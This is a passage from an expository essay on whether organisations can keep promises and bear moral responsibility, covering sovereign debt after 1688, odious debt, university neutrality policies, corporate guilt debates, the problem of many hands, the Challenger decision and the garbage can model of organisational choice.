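Individuals can use this escape route too, but observers seem to judge them more harshly for it. In experiments reported in *A Person--Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception*, Haran (2013) found that people associated contracts with promises more strongly when an individual had made the contract than when an organisation had. They tended to see an individual's breach as a moral wrong and an organisation's as a legitimate business decision. The difference disappeared when the contract described its obligations as promises.

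Kuipers worried that a corporation without shame would treat penalties as a cost of doing business. Haran's results suggest that outsiders partly accept this attitude, at least for contracts, and so put less social pressure on companies to keep them. But in Haran, Teichman and Feldman's *Formal and Social Enforcement in Response to Individual Versus Corporate Transgressions* (2016), participants judged companies more severely than individuals for negligence, though less severely for deliberate harm.

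### Why a powerful borrower is hard to believe

A court can seize a joinery firm's bank account, but a merchant who lent to a seventeenth-century king had no comparable remedy, because a ruler strong enough to raise taxes to repay a loan was also strong enough to keep the money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628, three years after his death.

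North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked why concern for reputation did not prevent this. The prospect of finding it harder to borrow again deters a king from defaulting only if he cares enough about the future. Suppose he owes £100,000, and good credit is worth £10,000 a year to him indefinitely. If he discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, his credit is worth £200,000 and he should repay. If a war threatens his throne and he discounts at 20 per cent, his credit is worth only £50,000 and he does better to default. Kings therefore had most reason to default in wartime, when they also most needed to borrow.

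North and Weingast argued that England solved the problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented many of the people with money to lend. New statutes set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. Judges became more independent of the Crown. From 1694 much of the lending went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop its own payments if the government had stopped paying interest.

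Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the cost of long-term borrowing eventually fell:

| Date of loan | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| January 1693 | 14% |
| July 1698 | 8% |
| March 1707 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | 5% |
| March 1728 | 4% |
| May 1731 | 3% |

Rates would probably have fallen faster if lenders had trusted the new arrangements at once. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that much of the change came from outside Britain. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional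 reform in the short run.

*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) defends a revised version of the original claim. Lenders who distrust a ruler may lend less and for shorter periods, because a higher interest rate gives the ruler more to gain by defaulting. The amount they lend is then better evidence of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £4.1 million by 1705 and £29.6 million by 1715.

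Cox also gave a different account of what had changed. Parliament began granting taxes for short periods, at first only six months for customs duties, so it could soon cut off a monarch who misused them. He calculated that Parliament could withdraw revenue worth about 7 per cent of James II's annual income and 69 per cent of William and Mary's. Parliament could also veto new borrowing. Cox thinks this mattered more than any veto over default, because if the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, either the monarch or Parliament could cause a default just by refusing to raise more.

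Cox's evidence on the quantity of lending is persuasive, though war with France also explains why the government wanted so much money. The English case therefore supports Railton's hope for mutual benefit in one important respect, because the Crown could do more once others could restrain it. But it took a generation for this restraint to bring England the best interest rates. Restraint was also not the only way to win lenders' trust, since France under Louis XIV was borrowing at around 5 per cent in the early 1690s.

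### When a new government disowns the debt

In February 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government cancelled the loans that the tsarist state had taken out, including all foreign loans. Hundreds of thousands of French savers had bought Russian bonds. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France 400 million dollars in settlement, a small part of what the bondholders had claimed.

The water board's successor accepted a debt that no living person had contracted, whereas the Bolsheviks held that the tsar's debts had never been the people's. Lenders had received some warning in December 1905, when the St Petersburg Soviet, a council of workers' delegates, announced that it would not allow repayment of loans the tsar took out while he was at war with his own people. French investors lent heavily to him again the next year.

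Alexander Sack, a Russian émigré jurist, set out a narrower version of the argument in 1927. He thought that a state's debts should normally survive a change of government, even a revolution. But if a despotic regime borrows to strengthen itself against the population, and its lenders know this, he considered the debt "odious", meaning that it belongs to the regime and ends when the regime falls.

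An arbitration in 1923 had already depended on a similar distinction. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and the Royal Bank of Canada paid his government money shortly before he fled. The arbitrator, the former US president William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica even though it had come to power unconstitutionally. But he rejected the bank's claim because the bank knew the money was for the personal use of Tinoco and his brother. In effect, he asked whether the ruler had borrowed for the state, much as a court might ask whether a director had borrowed for the company.

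Governments have been reluctant to use Sack's doctrine. South Africa's first democratic government kept paying the debts of the apartheid state, partly to protect its ability to borrow. The doctrine would make lenders more careful about lending to dictators, but it would also give every new government a reason to call its predecessor's debts odious. No international court has authority to decide all such disputes.

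### Universities' charters and opinions

The United States had settled a related question about a university a century before the Russian default. George III's 1769 charter put Dartmouth College under a board of trustees who chose their own successors. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature renamed the college a university, enlarged the board from 12 to 21 and created overseers with power over the board's decisions. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

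In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled for the trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He held that the charter was a contract, and the US Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. The donors who had relied on the charter were dead, but the college stood in their place. New Hampshire had likewise inherited the Crown's obligations under the charter, despite the American Revolution. Justice Joseph Story added that a state could reserve the right to amend the charters it granted. Many states then did so, which considerably weakened the protection for later corporations.

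A charter lets a university own land and sue for its records, but it does not settle whether the university should take a position on a war. The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), written by a faculty committee during the Vietnam War, argued that it generally should not. The report described a university as "the home and sponsor of critics", but not itself a critic. The committee worried that an official position would set the university against members who disagreed, and so discourage the dissent that the university exists to protect. This problem is separate from the discursive dilemma, which makes it hard for a group to reach a consistent view, because it would arise even if the majority's position were perfectly consistent.

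The committee allowed exceptions. It said a university should defend itself when society threatens its mission of free inquiry. It added that a university cannot avoid acting as an institution when it owns property, receives money or awards honours, and that in exceptional cases it may have to consider whether those activities are compatible with important social values. One member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the last point. He thought the university should conduct its business honourably but never use that business to promote moral or political values.

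Few universities followed Chicago until the disputes over Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and the war after it. *The Rising Tide of Statement Neutrality in Higher Education* (Arnold, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), written for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for neutrality policies, counted eight institutions in the United States and Canada with such policies before the attack and at least 148 by the end of 2024. The total overstates the number of separate decisions, since 15 public universities in North Carolina adopted their policies on the same day and 27 of the adoptions reflected state law. The College Fix later counted 157, compared with more than 2,600 four-year colleges in the United States. Adoption has continued. In Britain, a campaign group found formal commitments at 18 per cent of the 178 universities it examined, according to Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities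 publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’* (2026).

The American Association of University Professors doubts that a university can be neutral. Its council was too divided to take a side on neutrality in 1969, but *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025) is more critical of the idea. It argues that speaking, staying silent, selling investments and restricting protests are all choices that can help or harm academic freedom, so a university should judge them by their effects. This argument is most convincing for investments, because a university has to keep its money in something. It is less convincing for public statements about distant events, because a university can usually stay silent and still let its professors speak.

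Some administrators have wrongly applied institutional neutrality to students' speech. *Colleges Using Institutional Neutrality to Suppress Speech* (Moody, 2026) reported that college officials cited neutrality policies, and state laws against diversity programmes, when they made students remove words from flyers and theatre sets. Experts said the officials were misreading the rules. A student club's flyer does not express the university's opinion, even if the university paid to print it. The Kalven committee wanted the institution to keep quiet so that its students could speak freely.

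## Does the organisation itself bear obligations, or only the people in it?

In July 2015 executives of Mitsubishi Materials apologised in Los Angeles to James Murphy, a 94-year-old American. During the Second World War the company's predecessor had forced him and other prisoners of war to work in its mines. LeBar (2019) uses the apology to introduce the dispute over whether a company can be morally responsible for anything. If only individuals bear moral obligations, it is hard to say who owed Murphy the apology, since the executives had not imprisoned anybody and most of the people who had mistreated him were presumably dead.

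The legal rules about promises do not settle whether an organisation itself bears obligations, since a court may treat a company as a debtor simply for convenience. Maritime law, for example, lets creditors sue a ship, though nobody thinks the ship has done wrong.

### Three conditions for responsibility

List, adapting an earlier account by Pettit, proposes that something is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

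- **Moral agency:** it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A dog that bites a postman is not a moral agent. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled it does not know it is the wrong drug, and someone who is pushed and falls on a stranger has no control over the fall.

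A toy company might require its ethics committee to approve every new product. If an engineer reports that a magnet can fall out of one toy and injure a child who swallows it, the committee might decide that selling the toy would be wrong, and the company might then redesign it. This would look like moral agency, because the company would have reached a moral judgment through its own procedures and acted on it. If the sales director could routinely ignore the committee, the company could make moral judgments but not act on them.

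The engineer's report might never have reached the committee. The company would still meet the knowledge condition if the committee could have found the report by asking the laboratory, but perhaps not if a supplier had hidden the defect from everyone. To have control, the company must be able to stop its factories and shops from selling the toy. A subsidiary might fail this condition if its parent company dictated what it sold.

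An ethics committee therefore does not guarantee responsible conduct. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a 64-page code of ethics. In 1999 its board waived the code's conflict-of-interest rule so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. This does not show that Enron lacked moral agency, because the condition requires only a capacity. A person who knows a rule and chooses to ignore it is usually more to blame than someone who has never heard of it.

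The conditions seem to give companies a bad incentive, since a company might escape blame by abolishing its committee. To address this, List proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require these organisations to have enough assets or insurance to pay for any harm. List and Pettit add that blaming an organisation can encourage it to develop the capacities it lacks, much as parents encourage a child by treating it as slightly more responsible than it is. That may be a good reason to blame an organisation, but it does not show that the organisation was responsible when it did the harm.

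### Responsibility gaps

Suppose a water company's buyer chooses a cheaper pipe lining, its engineers raise the pressure, and its laboratory tests the water less often. Each change is safe on its own, and the staff who make it don't know about the other two. Together, the changes contaminate a town's water for a month. If one person had made all three, the townspeople would blame that person for recklessness, but no single employee seems to deserve that much blame.

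The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has defined such cases precisely. In List's version of the definition, a responsibility gap occurs when:

- a "merely minimal agent", which can act but cannot bear responsibility, does something;
- nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
- a normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

List's real example is the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987. Even if the responsibility of the people in a company doesn't fully account for the harm, that doesn't show that the company itself is responsible. List points out that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is to blame. Showing that a company is more than a minimal agent requires examining its capacities, and the amount of harm it did is not evidence about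 those.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, go further and reject the idea of a shortfall, because they think it wrongly assumes that every bad event comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Himmelreich's definition does not need that assumption, because it only compares the organisation with a person. But the comparison can mislead, because a person who made all three changes to the water supply would have known about all three, whereas nobody at the company did. The company's more obvious fault is that it had no procedure for checking whether its changes were safe together.

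### Can a company do wrong without feeling anything?

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2018) tentatively concludes that organisations feel nothing. It uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole.

Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, thinks a company's lack of feeling matters a great deal. In *The Unemotional Corporation*, Sepinwall (2014) argues that knowing an act is wrong requires being able to imagine suffering it, which requires memories of having felt something similar. Someone who had never felt humiliated could memorise a list of humiliating acts without understanding what was bad about them. Sepinwall also thinks that blame is partly meant to make its target feel bad, and that a company cannot feel bad. In a later chapter, Sepinwall argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it is not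 blameworthy, because it cannot experience guilt.

Kendy Hess, a philosopher at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts, disagrees. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, starts from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, which judges agents by the principles they act on. She considers three increasingly demanding accounts of what a moral agent must do:

1. It acts on principles that everyone could follow, and treats people as ends in themselves.
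2. It also gives itself these principles, and obeys them out of respect for the moral law.
3. It also draws, where necessary, on insights that come from empathy.

Hess argues that companies can meet all three standards without being conscious. The third is the most relevant to Sepinwall's argument. A hospital feels no grief, but it can ask bereaved parents how its staff should break the news of a child's death, and use their answers in its training.

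*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defends a similar view of moral agents in general. People believe many things, such as that Switzerland is a country, without any accompanying feeling, and Semler argues that acting for moral reasons does not require feeling either. But Semler also notes that companies have conscious members, and the hospital likewise relied on the parents' grief.

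Guilt is harder to replace than information. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) respond by describing guilt in terms of what it does. People who feel guilty believe they are to blame and keep their attention on what they did. They accept reproach, compensate the victim and try to change, at least partly because they did wrong, not just to protect their reputations. Björnsson and Hess argue that anything in a state that works this way has what moral agency requires, even if the state involves no feeling.

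Björnsson and Hess imagine a chemical manufacturer, Acme, that a competitor accuses of polluting a river. A quick internal investigation suggests that the accusation may be true, and Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands managers, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts the expensive work of assessing the damage. Staff become more careful with chemicals, and the habit lasts. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme was innocent. When the consultant later discovers that the competitor caused the pollution, Acme withdraws its apologies and publishes the evidence, which Björnsson and Hess describe as the corporate equivalent of indignation.

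The story makes corporate guilt easier to imagine, but Acme acts only after a public outcry, and a company that cared only about its reputation might do the same. Björnsson and Hess reply that a policy of compensating victims can become automatic, even if the company first adopted it to protect its image. That is possible, but it would be better evidence if a company discovered its own pollution when nobody else knew, then reported it and paid for the damage.

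Björnsson and Hess have more trouble accounting for the idea that guilt should hurt. They suggest that a company goes through internal conflict when it reforms its values, and that it wants to avoid this conflict much as a person wants to avoid pain. But ordinary changes such as moving offices can also disrupt a company, and someone who wants the wrongdoer to suffer will probably find disruption a poor substitute for pain.

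Sepinwall may therefore be right that one ordinary purpose of blame makes no sense when the target is a company, but companies could still have obligations. Someone who felt no guilt about polluting a river would still have a duty to clean it up. Railton's argument requires only that companies have obligations, not that they feel guilt. Sepinwall thinks that punishing companies can be justified if it deters wrongdoing, and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* quotes her as saying that her argument gives them no "blank check".

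### Can anything but a person begin an action?

Velasquez's objection that only people originate actions does not depend on feelings. The philosopher David Rönnegard has defended a similar view. Bhargava and Velasquez now argue that companies would not be to blame for wrongdoing even if they had real beliefs and intentions. If some of the people who carried out the wrongdoing are to blame, the company has an excuse, because it can act only through its members and cannot refuse what they make it do. Bhargava and Velasquez compare it to someone who cannot help committing a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered their brain. If none of the members is to blame, anyone who blames the company must still show that it committed the act, and its having beliefs and intentions is not enough to show that.

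The neuroscientist is a good comparison for Aron Salomon's boot company, which did whatever Salomon decided, but a poor one for most large companies. Björnsson and Hess point out that a person's decisions also depend on brain processes the person does not direct. People are still responsible for their decisions as long as their own values and reasoning largely shape those processes. Similarly, Acme's employees affect what Acme does, but Acme's policies, training and promotions largely shape how they do it. Unlike the neuroscientist, who overrides the victim's values, an employee who follows company policy puts the company's values into practice.

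An employee, unlike a brain cell, can refuse. If every clerk at a bank refused to apply a discriminatory lending rule, the bank could not apply it. But when one clerk refuses, a colleague will usually process the application instead. Each clerk controls their own part but has very little control over what the bank does.

Bhargava and Velasquez expect that if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, they would start to remove the group's racist policies. That seems likely, but the bank's rule might keep excluding people until somebody noticed its effects. Until then, the discrimination would come from the rule, not from anyone's present wish to discriminate.

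The argument also doesn't show that a member's guilt excuses the company. If a landlord hires someone to burn down a building, both are responsible for the fire. Björnsson and Hess use the same reasoning to argue that a company and its senior managers can both be to blame.

### Does being designed excuse an organisation?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, argue that organisations are too dependent on the people who create them to be responsible. In their view, people set up an organisation for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of its values, and choose the procedures it will use to reflect on those values. Even when the organisation departs from its members' opinions, it does so because they designed it that way. The owners in Pettit's example, for instance, agreed to a voting procedure that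 could commit their company to a pay sacrifice they all opposed.

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) similarly argues that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires. The paper draws on a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann happily spends twelve hours a day on philosophy. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, because Beth did not acquire her new values through her own reflection and cannot get rid of them.

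Organisations often have more freedom than Beth to change their values. The March of Dimes gave up its original purpose once it had a polio vaccine, and many companies have left the trade they began in. An organisation's members also may not have designed it. Dartmouth's present trustees joined a college whose basic purposes other people set out in 1769. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that an organisation still needs its current members to change anything, but that reply again depends on whether acting through people makes an organisation their instrument.

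In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) rejects the more general assumption that design rules out responsibility, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory. This is plausible, because parents and teachers also try to shape children's values, and the children usually grow up to be responsible adults. Hakli and Mäkelä would answer that the kind of influence matters, since people can normally reject what their upbringing taught them. If so, an organisation's responsibility depends on whether it can revise its aims, which varies between organisations.

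Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that design resembles covert manipulation but makes an exception for organisations, arguing that their human members let them overcome the influence of their design. The drawback of this defence is that it makes an organisation's responsibility depend on the freedom of the people in it.

### Is an organisation's ability to reason borrowed?

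Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons. A farmer can fence a fox out but cannot persuade it that stealing hens is wrong. If a council plans to close a library, a resident can argue that the closure would be unfair to people without cars, and the council can defend the plan or change it.

Only a person can read the resident's letter and understand it, but on List's view the council can still be conversable in its own right. He considers the objection that an organisation merely borrows this ability from its staff, and replies that the organisation as a whole only has to respond to reasons, however it does so. He thinks different mechanisms could produce the same ability, just as birds and helicopters fly in different ways.

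Ordinary dealings with organisations partly support List. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because she has changed jobs three times. She explains that each move was a promotion. The clerk agrees that the refusal makes no sense but cannot change it, and nobody who can will read her complaint. She has persuaded the clerk without having any effect on the bank. Or suppose a student appeals against a failed exam because one marker never read the second half of the script. The appeal panel's members dislike the student and doubt that the work deserved to pass, but they order a new marking because university rules entitle every student to a full one. The university responds to a reason that would not have moved the panel members acting for themselves.

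An organisation can therefore be less conversable than its members, or respond to reasons they would ignore. This depends on its procedures, so conversability is a property of the organisation and not just of its staff. But the procedures work only because the staff can already understand reasons. Organisations are evidence only that people can build a reasoning agent out of other reasoning agents. List acknowledges that an AI system has no human members to supply the ability to understand reasons.

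### What members still answer for

Holding an organisation responsible does not require treating its members as innocent. List argues that people can be responsible for what an organisation does if they have played at least one of these roles:

- **Enacting:** they carried out the act knowingly, willingly and without coercion, for example as managers or officials.
- **Authorising:** they had authority over the organisation, for example as directors, owners, shareholders or regulators.
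- **Designing:** they shaped how the organisation works, for example as founders or policy makers.

Suppose a care home neglects its residents. A manager who knowingly leaves a night shift short of staff has an enacting role. The directors who approved the staffing budget have an authorising role, and whoever decided to send complaints to the marketing department has a designing role. A cook helps to keep the home running but has none of these roles in the neglect. List's categories help identify who may be responsible, but not how much responsibility each person bears. Someone with a few shares in a pension fund authorises very little, and a founder may have designed a good system that later managers ruined.

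Velasquez worries that blaming the organisation will let the people at fault escape blame. In principle it need not. Bhargava and Velasquez themselves argue, when they criticise responsibility gaps, that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out. If so, blaming a care home more does not mean blaming its manager less.

In practice the worry is more serious, because prosecutors have limited time and a company may be willing to pay a fine to end an investigation. Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, studied 306 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which US federal prosecutors made agreements with organisations instead of seeking to convict them. They charged officers or employees in only about a third of these cases. This fits Velasquez's fear but does not prove it, because in some of the other cases there may have been no individual whom prosecutors could fairly have charged.

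Pettit argues that blaming an organisation can also make its members behave better. If a company has to answer for what its managers do, its shareholders have a reason to watch the managers more closely. John Hasnas, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, accepts that this may work but considers it unjust, because it punishes people who took no part in the wrong. A fine can reduce the value of a pensioner's shares or lead to a cleaner losing their job.

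As Fourie recounts, several writers argued after the Second World War that the German people as a whole were responsible for Nazi atrocities. In 1948 the philosopher H. D. Lewis replied that only individuals act and answer for their actions, and that respect for individual dignity requires us to recognise this. Lewis's argument is strong against blaming a people, which has no procedure for making decisions and includes children and opponents of the regime, but weaker against holding a state to its obligations. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel 3 billion marks, and some of the taxpayers who funded this had resisted the Nazis or had been too young to vote. They were paying the state's debt, as they might have paid interest on an old government bond, and nobody had to think them guilty to ask them to pay.

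## Why is it often impossible to say who decided, or why?

Suppose a town council closes a swimming pool and a swimmer asks why. If the head of leisure services closed it because an engineer told her the roof was unsafe, the question has an answer, even if she keeps the engineer's report in a locked drawer. But suppose instead that three of the five councillors voted for closure, one to save money, another to free the site for housing, and the third in exchange for a new bus route. The swimmer could read every email and interview every councillor without finding the council's reason, because the majority never agreed on one.

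Railton's remark that organisations are not fully transparent applies both when the reason for a decision is hidden and when there never was one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to control an organisation, because a disclosure rule can only reveal reasons that exist. An answer may also be scattered across several people's files, so that somebody has to put it together.

### Many hands

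In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Suppose a hospital has to give a stroke patient a drug within 60 minutes of arrival. Six staff members must each complete one task first, and the tasks should take 40 minutes in total. One night each person takes five minutes too long, so the patient gets the drug after 70 minutes, when it is too late to help. Any one of the delays would have been harmless by itself, since the patient would have had the drug after 45 minutes. But no one person could have prevented the harm by being prompt, since the drug would still have arrived after 65 minutes.

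If the hospital kept no record of the times, the patient's family cannot tell who was slow. But even a perfect record would not identify one person who caused the harm. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a person's act. Here, avoiding any single one of the six delays would not have prevented the harm, so by this test nobody caused it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, avoids this result with a modified test, which also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient causes. If one of the six people had been on time, the other five delays would have been just enough to make the drug late, and each of the five would have been necessary. All six therefore contributed to the harm. Thompson similarly rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which a clerk applying a bank's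 discriminatory rule might offer. If the excuse clears one clerk, it clears every other clerk too, and nobody is responsible.

Thompson thinks investigators often give up too soon on finding individuals responsible. They may do better to ask a narrower question, such as who let the hospital run its stroke service without timing it. A manager who did not know about the delays may still be at fault if any competent manager would have expected them. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. For example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

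Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm done by an organisation often exceeds the sum of its members' faults, which leaves a responsibility gap like those List describes. In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens described a paradox of shared responsibility, in which each person's share shrinks as more people become involved. Many people inside organisations probably feel less responsible for this reason, even if Bhargava and Velasquez are right that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out.

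Sometimes investigators could name individuals and decide not to. The 9/11 Commission's report held no official personally accountable for the US government's failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission's members said they aimed to give a full account and identify lessons. As Thompson recounts, one of the two chairs later said that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". The lack of names is therefore poor evidence that nobody was to blame.

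### Knowledge that nobody puts together

The same attacks are an example of scattered knowledge. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flying schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behaviour had worried his instructors. CIA officers had learned more than a year earlier that one suspected al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody combined these facts in time. They are much easier to connect now than they were among thousands of other reports, so even an alert official might not have foreseen the plot.

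Investigators can often find out what each official knew, but whether the government itself knew something depends on a rule for combining its officials' knowledge. American courts faced this problem when prosecutors charged the Bank of New England with failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000, the reporting threshold, by using several cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. An appeals court approved this instruction in 1987, reasoning that companies should not be able to escape the law by dividing information among their staff.

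That is a sensible reason for the rule, but the rule can treat a company as knowing something it had no practical way to work out. List's condition for responsibility, that the organisation had reasonable access to the information, seems fairer. A bank can easily total one customer's withdrawals on one day, but it may have no reason to compare a cashier's remark in Boston with a letter in another branch. Courts have also been more reluctant to combine what several innocent employees knew and call the result an intention to defraud.

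### How routine reports hid the danger to Challenger

Information can get lost on its way up an organisation even when everyone follows the reporting rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

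The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and four Thiokol managers then overruled their engineers. One senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not hear about the dispute.

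That part of the story has identifiable decision makers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked the harder question of why NASA had kept flying for years with O-ring seals it knew were being damaged. The original design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. Later damage of the same kind looked normal because they had already accepted it. When they found worse damage, they analysed and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

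The reports that went to senior managers made the danger harder to see. Before each flight, reviews passed up through four levels, from the contractors to the top of NASA. The presentations got shorter at each level and concentrated on what had changed since the previous flight. Once engineers had classified a problem as an acceptable risk, it no longer counted as a change, so it might get one line or none. Vaughan called the result structural secrecy. Senior managers did not learn how uncertain the engineers were, though nobody had set out to deceive them.

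The information about cold was scattered too. After the accident, a presidential commission compared the temperatures of all the earlier flights. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C) had suffered seal damage, but only three of about twenty warmer flights had. Thiokol had the figures, but its engineers did not present them together on the night before the launch. They had concentrated on the flights with damage, and because damage had occurred at both high and low temperatures, the pattern was hard to see.

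The commission could assemble that answer from existing records. But no record could show who had decided to accept seals as unsafe as Challenger's, because no one had faced that decision. Engineers and managers had accepted slightly more damage on one flight after another. Vaughan's explanation fits those years better than it fits the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's managers heard the warning unfiltered from their own engineers and overruled it.

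### The garbage can model

Everyone at Thiokol and NASA that evening at least agreed that they were discussing whether to launch. In some organisations, the subject of a decision changes while people are making it. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen developed a theory of this from studies of universities. They called universities "organized anarchies", meaning that their goals are inconsistent or vague, their members do not fully understand how they work, and the people involved in a decision keep changing. They thought every organisation was partly like this some of the time.

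Their theory has four streams, which flow through an organisation more or less independently:

- Problems, which can be anything that worries people, including pay, status, family troubles and the state of the world.
- Solutions, which people often have before they have found a problem. Someone who has a computer to sell, for example, goes looking for a use for it.
- Participants, who come and go according to what else they have to do.
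- Choice opportunities, which are occasions when the organisation has to decide something, such as whom to hire or how to spend money.

A choice opportunity is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Suppose a history department must appoint a lecturer, and its members use the meetings to argue about teaching loads and the neglect of ancient history. One professor, who has long wanted the department to hire a specialist in medieval trade, proposes one. After weeks of deadlock, the dean announces a review of the curriculum. Everyone takes their arguments to the review, and the department appoints the medievalist in ten minutes. The appointment settles none of the arguments, and nobody could honestly say that the department chose her because it had decided to strengthen medieval history.

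Cohen and colleagues distinguished three ways people reach decisions. In a decision by resolution, people work on the problems attached to a choice until they solve them. In a decision by oversight, they make the choice quickly while the problems are attached to other choices. In a decision by flight, the problems move to a more attractive choice, and people can then decide without solving them, as the history department did.

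They tested these ideas with a computer simulation. Each run had 10 participants, 10 choices and 20 problems, and lasted 20 rounds. One choice and two problems arrived in each of the first ten rounds. The participants had 5.5 units of energy between them per round, but only 60 per cent was effective, which gave them 66 useful units over the run. Each problem needed 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units, depending on whether the load was light, moderate or heavy. A choice was complete once participants had put enough energy into it to cover all the problems then attached to it. In each round, every participant and every problem went to whichever available choice seemed closest to completion.

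Cohen and colleagues varied the load, the choices open to each problem, the choices open to each participant, and the division of energy among participants. With three settings for each, there were 81 kinds of organisation. They ran each kind with four different orders of arrival, making 324 runs. Problems were resolved in only 40 per cent of the completed choices, and flight and oversight together accounted for the other 60 per cent. The percentage of choices that resolved problems varied a good deal:

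| Load | Any problem can go to any choice | Important problems can go to more choices | Each problem can go to only one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Even under a heavy load, the simulated organisations in principle had exactly enough energy to solve all 20 of their problems, which needed 3.3 units each, or 66 in total. On average, they made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 problems unsolved. An outsider who saw only the list of decisions would have thought the organisations much more effective than they were.

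Important choices were especially likely to be made without solving any problem. In the runs that ranked choices by importance, 86 per cent of the important choices that arrived early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54 per cent of the early unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues suggested that this might be why important decisions in complex organisations often seem "to just happen".

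They also used the model to predict what would happen to American universities as money became scarce. In a large, rich university, the share of decisions that resolved problems would fall from 68 to 21 per cent and later recover to 65 per cent. They joked that magazines would soon be full of articles about how a new president had guided such a university back to peace and progress. In the model, the recovery comes from changes in workload and structure, whoever the president is. If real universities work like this, people may credit leaders with improvements they did not cause.

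### How well the model has held up

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original simulation and found that its participants and problems moved in lockstep. This is almost the opposite of the theory, in which people, problems and solutions meet largely by accident. They concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible and that later work had made many of the difficulties worse.

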